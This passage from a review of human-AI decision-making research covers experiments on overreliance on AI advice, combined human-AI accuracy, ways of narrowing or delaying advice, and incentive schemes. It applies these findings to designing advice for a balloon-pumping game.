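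The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy on the 122 such test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the AI's 37.7%. They adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when its main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

The 61% overstates overreliance because people saw two suggestions, and one could still be correct in these cases. Of those who adopted a suggestion, 22% were right, so about 48% of all answers to these questions were wrong suggestions that people had accepted. Without help, people were right on only 19% of the same questions, compared with 25% with the suggestions, so most of them had no better answer of their own to give up.

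More direct evidence comes from the questions on which neither suggestion was right. On 15 of these, most people without help were right, but most of those who saw the suggestions were wrong. Xu and colleagues found that many of these questions were tedious to check or depended on personal judgment, such as what makes a cartoon caption funny.

Xu and colleagues also tried dividing the work. The AI broke each question into parts, answered the parts it was sure of and left the rest to people. On factual questions that required several searches, the combined answers were right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people and 30% for the AI, but there were only about 20 questions. On reading comprehension, the combined answers were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people. The AI alone also scored 62.5%, and people received only 0.5% of the parts, so the combined result was essentially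 the AI's own. On advanced science questions, dividing the work lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points.

A clearer success comes from fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI fact-check 1,918 sentences written by another AI. The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for majority votes of several people. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the majority vote otherwise, which raised accuracy to 89.3%.

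This worked because the majority vote was more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest (71.3% against 60.5%). The researchers picked the confidence cut-off partly because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but a range of other cut-offs also did better than the AI alone. When people could see the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. The evidence stopped helping as people gained practice, so experiments that measure a joint result only once may be misleading.

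| Task | People alone | AI alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, person decides | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures, person decides | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Mixed hard questions, computer chooses by confidence | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Fact-checking, computer chooses by confidence | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Fact-checking, same but people also see evidence | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% |

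In the last three rows, "people alone" means a majority vote. A vote is harder for the joint result to beat than one person's judgment, but it takes more work because several people have to examine every case.

With two sizes of balloon, the software could not use its confidence to decide which balloons to hand over to the player. It has no information about size, so its confidence would be the same for every balloon. Only the player knows when the advice is bad, so the player's willingness to reject it is essential.

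### A banker between the AI and the customer

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large German savings bank that compared advice from an AI with advice from a banker who had used the AI. The researchers trained a model on about a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would fail to repay. Its predictions were correct for 73% of loans not used in training. Twenty-seven bankers then each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's estimate of the risk and gave a final recommendation on whether to invest. They earned money for correct recommendations.

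The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases, so the bankers were not simply copying it. Their recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that adding a banker improved the advice.

The researchers then recruited customers at two branches and analysed data from 130 of them. For each of ten loans, customers received €100 to invest or keep, and decided first without advice and then with it. A lottery determined which customers received the proceeds of one of their decisions. Some customers learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. The rest received the same banker-and-AI advice but were told only about the banker.

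The AI and the bankers gave identical advice on four of the ten loans, which allows a direct comparison. Customers' final decisions on these loans matched the advice 79.2% of the time when a banker had worked with the AI and 68.3% of the time when the advice came from the AI alone. The simple test used here overstates the certainty of this difference because it treats each customer's four decisions as if four different people had made them. A fuller analysis of all ten loans corrected for this and still found a reliable difference.

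Customers who knew only that a banker was involved followed the advice about as often as those who knew that both a banker and AI were. Yang and colleagues conclude that the effect did not come from a belief that bankers and AI have complementary strengths. In a further online experiment, they also found no sign that it came from expectations of better advice, such as a belief that bankers know more than software. People seemed to feel more comfortable trusting advice that involved a human, especially when an investment was risky.

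In the balloon task, players might likewise accept the software's recommendation more readily if a person introduced it, even if the number was the same. Whether that would help them depends on how good the recommendation is. At the bank, following the advice more often helped because seven of the ten recommendations were right, whether they came from the AI or the bankers. If customers had matched the advice 11 percentage points more often on every loan, their share of correct decisions would have risen by about four percentage points. If only three recommendations had been right, the same change would have lowered it by about four.

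## Experiments that change how advice is given

The bank's customers followed the same recommendation more often when a banker was involved, so the way people receive advice can matter as well as its content. Researchers have tried several ways to help people use advice better without improving the advice. They tested most of these methods on separate judgements, such as matching faces or labelling pictures, in which one choice does not affect the next. The exceptions used chess and a firefighting game, and only the firefighting game involves chance, as the balloon task does.

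### Narrowing the options

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that removes the options an AI rates as poor and lets the person choose among the rest. The researchers tested it in a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may spread from the other burning tiles to their neighbours. A burning tile left alone burns out after three steps. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles at the end.

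The system chooses which burning tiles to offer in five steps.

1. The AI, a neural network trained on the game, gives every burning tile a value.
2. The system rescales these values so that the best tile has a value of 1 and the worst has 0.
3. It adds a small random boost, usually less than 0.02, to every value except the best.
4. It offers the best tile, along with every tile whose boosted value is within a margin ε of the best.
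5. The player picks one of the offered tiles.

Suppose four burning tiles have values of 1, 0.95, 0.80 and 0. A margin of 0.1 leaves the player two tiles to choose from, and a margin of 0.25 leaves three. With a margin of 0, the player can almost always pick only the tile the AI rates highest, so the AI is in effect playing alone. With a margin of 1, the player can pick any tile, as they could without the AI. So if the researchers can find the best margin, the average result cannot be worse than that of either the person or the AI alone.

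The random boost makes the search easier because a small change in the margin then changes the average score only slightly, so testing one margin gives information about nearby margins. The search first splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tests the midpoint of each half in a few games. It drops any part that scores far below the best, splits the remaining parts in half and repeats the test with more games and a stricter cut-off. With the researchers' settings, each midpoint gets four games in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third.

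In the experiment, 1,600 people played ten games each with various margins. With the best margin, around 0.1, they did 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI. The game's reward counts the tiles lost to fire, so if people alone lost 50 tiles, the AI would lose about 36 and the two together about 35. This counts as complementarity, but the person contributes less than one tile in this example. People beat the AI at several margins, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers picked the best of about 45 margins using the same games, so the 2.31% is probably a little too high.

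Finding the margin can also be expensive. The experiment cost £5,280, and the researchers later tested their search method on the recorded results. One simulated search used 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played. Another drawback is that players cannot choose an excluded tile even when they have a good reason to.

### Changing what the advice contains

An adviser can also point out that a decision is important without saying what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games under three conditions. At critical moments, an AI revealed the best move, flagged the position as important or gave no help.

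Revealing a good move helped players most at that moment, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the following moves, when they had no help. Flagging that a good move existed, without revealing it, helped less at first, but players also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. For expert players, flags provided over 70% of the benefit of revealing the move. Weaker players gained less from flags, presumably because knowing that a good move exists doesn't help much if they can't find it.

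Poulidis and colleagues think players who were given the best move put in less effort and lost their train of thought. Another possibility is that the move led to positions they did not understand, since a player who would not have found it may not see the plan behind it either.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, addressed this second problem. They used records of online games to model how players of different strengths choose moves and how their games usually end. Their system looks for the move with the largest gain, calculated as

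gain = expected result if the player makes this move and then plays as usual − expected result without help.

A chess engine, by contrast, picks the best move for a player who will make no mistakes afterwards. In an experiment with 20 players and 600 games, the new system improved the results of weak and average players, while strong players did about as well with it as with the engine's moves. In the researchers' model, the system replaces the player's move, so the results do not show how often people would accept such moves as advice.

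In the balloon task, the best advice also depends on what the player will do next. After 50 pumps, a player can cash out for 50 points or aim for 64 pumps, which is worth about 52.5 points on average. Advice to continue is right if the player will stop at 64. But if the player tends to aim for 100, continuing is worth only about 36 points on average, and cashing out is the better advice.

Showing people the answer may also slow learning. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students. All of them received flags at important positions and feedback after moving, but a randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move. Students with the button improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those without it. The students with the button also completed fewer training games, so part of the gap may come from less practice. They used the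 button more as the weeks passed, even though they recognised the danger of relying on it.

A simpler approach is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify images of fictional tissue samples, first with a biased AI and then alone. People who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions and picked up less of its bias than people who read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors also reduced the bias people picked up, but people who received the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

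### Delaying advice or waiting for a request

If people see advice before they have thought about a problem, it may shape all their later thinking about it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of holding back advice. Participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from software that was right about 92.5% of the time. Each pair was a separate judgement, though the top 10% of participants earned a bonus.

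In one experiment, 80 people saw the software's answer immediately on half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half. When they had to ask, they did so 27% of the time, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when they saw the answer immediately. When the software was right, having to ask made them slightly less accurate, because they missed some useful advice. When it was wrong, having to ask made them somewhat more accurate, but the difference was not reliable. People who asked for advice usually followed it, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

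In another experiment, 77 people always saw the software's answer, but in some blocks they saw its rating of how similar the faces were only if they asked. They asked on 13% of pairs, and their overall accuracy did not improve either. They seem to have asked when they doubted the answer, and they then rejected it more often, even when it was right.

In a third experiment, 86 people saw advice only when it contradicted their first answer, which happened on about 15% of pairs. The table compares their final answers with the answers people gave when they saw the advice immediately.

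| Final answer, as a share of all pairs | Advice shown immediately | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Wrong, although the software was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong, and the same as the software's | 2.1% | 2.8% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delayed advice can reduce overreliance but increases underreliance. That may be true of advice on request, but these figures suggest the opposite for advice shown only after a disagreement. People rejected correct advice less often when they saw it this way. When the software was wrong, about 26% of their first answers were wrong, and this rose to 38% after the disagreement message, compared with 28% with immediate advice.

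The researchers report lower overreliance after disagreements because they exclude people whose first answer already matched the software's error. With immediate advice, they cannot identify these people, so they count them as overreliant. When both groups include them, the disagreement message seems to have made people more willing to change their answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Each block of 40 pairs had only three wrong predictions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

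*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the British research company the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), describes a larger trial of access to advice. In it, 3,793 adults in the UK and the US answered questions about imaginary situations. One group had no help, and another could click to consult a chatbot. According to the summary, a third group saw advice by default, but according to the description of the method, they had to send the chatbot a message before they could answer. A fourth group had the same access, but their chatbot encouraged them to reflect instead of giving answers.

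One question resembled the situation after a balloon bursts. Participants imagined driving a taxi passenger to the airport on a route that makes 11% of drivers late instead of one that makes 15% late. Some read that they had arrived on time, and others that the passenger had missed the flight. Among participants without a chatbot, the share who would switch to the worse route was 32 percentage points higher after a missed flight than after an on-time arrival. In the third group, the difference was 10 points, significantly smaller than in the groups that could click for help or had the reflective chatbot. The third group was also less likely to stick with a bad choice just because they had already paid for it.

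The chatbot did not always help. When people chose between magazine subscriptions, it identified an option designed to make the most expensive one look attractive, but still recommended the most expensive one. The reflective chatbot made people's answers to two similar moral dilemmas more consistent, but had no comparable success with the other questions.

The typical participant took about six minutes without a chatbot and nearly ten in the third and fourth groups. The share who finished also fell, from 94% to 70% and 65%. The people who stayed may have been more patient or careful, which would exaggerate the chatbot's benefit. When everyone later answered two new questions without a chatbot, BIT found no significant differences between the groups.

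### Paying people to think

*When Thinking Pays Off* turns the trade-off between effort and accuracy into a rule. A person who cares about both money and effort accepts the AI's answer if

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort/(reward + penalty).

Suppose a right answer pays six pence, a wrong one loses nothing, and the effort of thinking feels as bad as losing a penny. Thinking is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone will therefore accept advice that is right only 65% of the time. This person overrelies on the AI without having misjudged its accuracy.

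The researchers tested whether a bonus for independent answers would solve the problem. They asked 180 people to classify 30 distorted pictures within five minutes. For each picture, people could accept the AI's answer or classify the picture themselves. All three payment schemes paid at most £1.80.

| Payment for a correct answer | Accepting the AI's answer | Working alone, AI unsure | Working alone, AI confident |
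|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | 6p | 6p |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 6p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 9p | 3p |

The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved the joint results. With the fixed bonus, people sacrificed accuracy for the extra money, because working alone could pay more even when the AI was more accurate. Someone who is right half the time earns an average of three pence by working alone, but only 2.7 pence by accepting an AI that is right 90% of the time. The targeted bonus avoids this by paying for independent work only when the AI is unsure, so it depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors.

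The same rule predicts that higher stakes should reduce overreliance, because effort then matters less compared with the money. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. Each correct answer earned 50 cents. For some reviews, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, and for others, people had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the 50 cents.

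The first version of the paper reported that pressure improved people's use of advice, but the revised version describes mixed and mostly negative effects. When the AI was wrong, the threat of losing money reduced how often people kept a correct answer, by 6% without an explanation of the AI's answer and by 8% with a written one. The regression analysis found that pressure affected accuracy but did not confirm an effect on either kind of reliance. Under the time limit, people took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, and their accuracy fell slightly.

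Higher stakes may have failed here because thinking harder did not help much. People do little better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so those who worried about losing money had little reason to trust their own judgement. The AI was also designed to be wrong on half of the reviews, and participants received no feedback that could have taught them this. Higher stakes might work better in the balloon task if players know the burst rule, because they can then work out a good answer.

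### Adapting advice to the person

The same way of giving advice may suit some people and harm others. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried to identify people who overrely on AI and give them different assistance. Participants played doctors with 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible. Each alien was a separate logic puzzle, so one treatment did not affect the next, except that time spent on one alien left less for the others.

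The researchers gave wrong advice on a few puzzles to see who would follow it. Two well-chosen puzzles of this kind were enough to predict with over 90% accuracy whether a participant would be in the more overreliant half. The researchers then used earlier data to decide whether each person should see advice immediately, after giving a first answer, or not at all. For example, people who overrelied saw no advice when the AI was uncertain. Others could still see it because they were more likely to notice an error and use what they had learned to find the right answer.

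The method improved accuracy among people who overrelied but made little difference to the rest. It requires someone to know the right answers to the test puzzles, and people who follow the bad advice suffer the consequences. The type of help people saw early on also seemed to affect how they used later advice, so a system may have to track how its earlier help has affected each user.

A system can also learn how much help to give. In 2026, Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) described one that uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions. It chooses whether to show a full recommendation, give part of an explanation or withhold the answer, based on the person's skill, how much they enjoy thinking and how confident the AI is.

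Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the system in two online experiments, with 316 and 964 people. Participants chose exercise plans for a series of fictional patients, again as separate judgements. They made more accurate decisions with a version trained to maximise accuracy than with an AI that always gave a recommendation and explanation. According to Harvard SEAS, their decisions were often better than those of either people or the AI alone.

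Researchers can also train such a system to help people learn. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a similar system with four types of help and found learning harder to improve than immediate accuracy. Learning matters for a balloon player who will later play without advice. Rewarding a recommender only for the current score does not train it to withhold answers so that the player can practise.

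### What could work in the balloon task

Narrowing the options would require a version of the balloon task in which players choose their number of pumps in advance. If the only options are to pump or to cash out, their rescaled values are always 1 and 0, so almost any margin leaves the player no choice. If players could plan from 1 to 128 pumps, a margin of 0.1 would allow plans of 44 to 84. A player who wanted to pump 30 times would have to choose at least 44, and choosing 44 would raise their average from 23.0 points to 28.9. But the software alone averages 32.0, so letting the player choose can only lower the result.

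Letting the player choose could help in the game with two sizes of balloon, because only the player can see the size. The best plan for a small balloon is 16 pumps. The software would need a margin of about 0.31 to keep that option available, which would allow anything from 16 to about 100 pumps. A cautious player who prefers 30 pumps on large balloons and 10 on small ones would probably choose 30 and 16. They would average 15.5 points, more than the 14.9 they earn alone but less than the software's 16.0. Narrowing the options would work only with players who choose well among those that remain.

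Flags would be easier to test. Gummerum and colleagues' robot asked players who tried to cash out, "Are you sure? Why not try one more?" The first question prompts the player to think, while the second recommends a choice. An experimenter could give each question to a different group and then have everyone play without the robot. The chess results suggest that the recommendation would have a larger effect at first, but that players who heard only the first question would do better later.

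Software could also wait for the player to state a plan and give advice only if its recommendation differed. It could ignore differences of a few pumps, which hardly affect earnings. Players would receive advice less often, but if they reacted as people did in the face-matching experiment, they would take both good and bad advice more seriously.

The effect of changing the payment per pump would be harder to study. People pump less when each pump is worth more, even without advice, so each pay level would need its own control group without a recommender. Adding test balloons with deliberately bad advice would be simpler. A player who knows the burst rule and plans 30 pumps, but accepts a suggestion of 20, loses a few points and shows a tendency to overrely on the advice.

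The game with two sizes of balloon would also give a clear standard for success. The cautious player averages

14.9 + 4.5H − 3.4F

points, where H is how often they accept the software's advice on large balloons, when it is good, and F is how often they accept it on small ones, when it is bad. To achieve complementarity, they have to average more than the software's 16.0.

At the acceptance rates in Berger and colleagues' datasets (H = 34%, F = 20%), the player falls just short of beating the software. Raising H to 40% without changing F would be just enough to beat it. Raising both to 45% would leave the player further behind, at 15.4 points, despite following more good advice.

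A good score with advice doesn't show how players would do once the advice stops. The experiment should therefore end with a set of balloons that everyone plays without advice, including a group that never had a recommender. If players who had received advice did worse than that group, the intervention would have improved their results only by making them dependent on the software.
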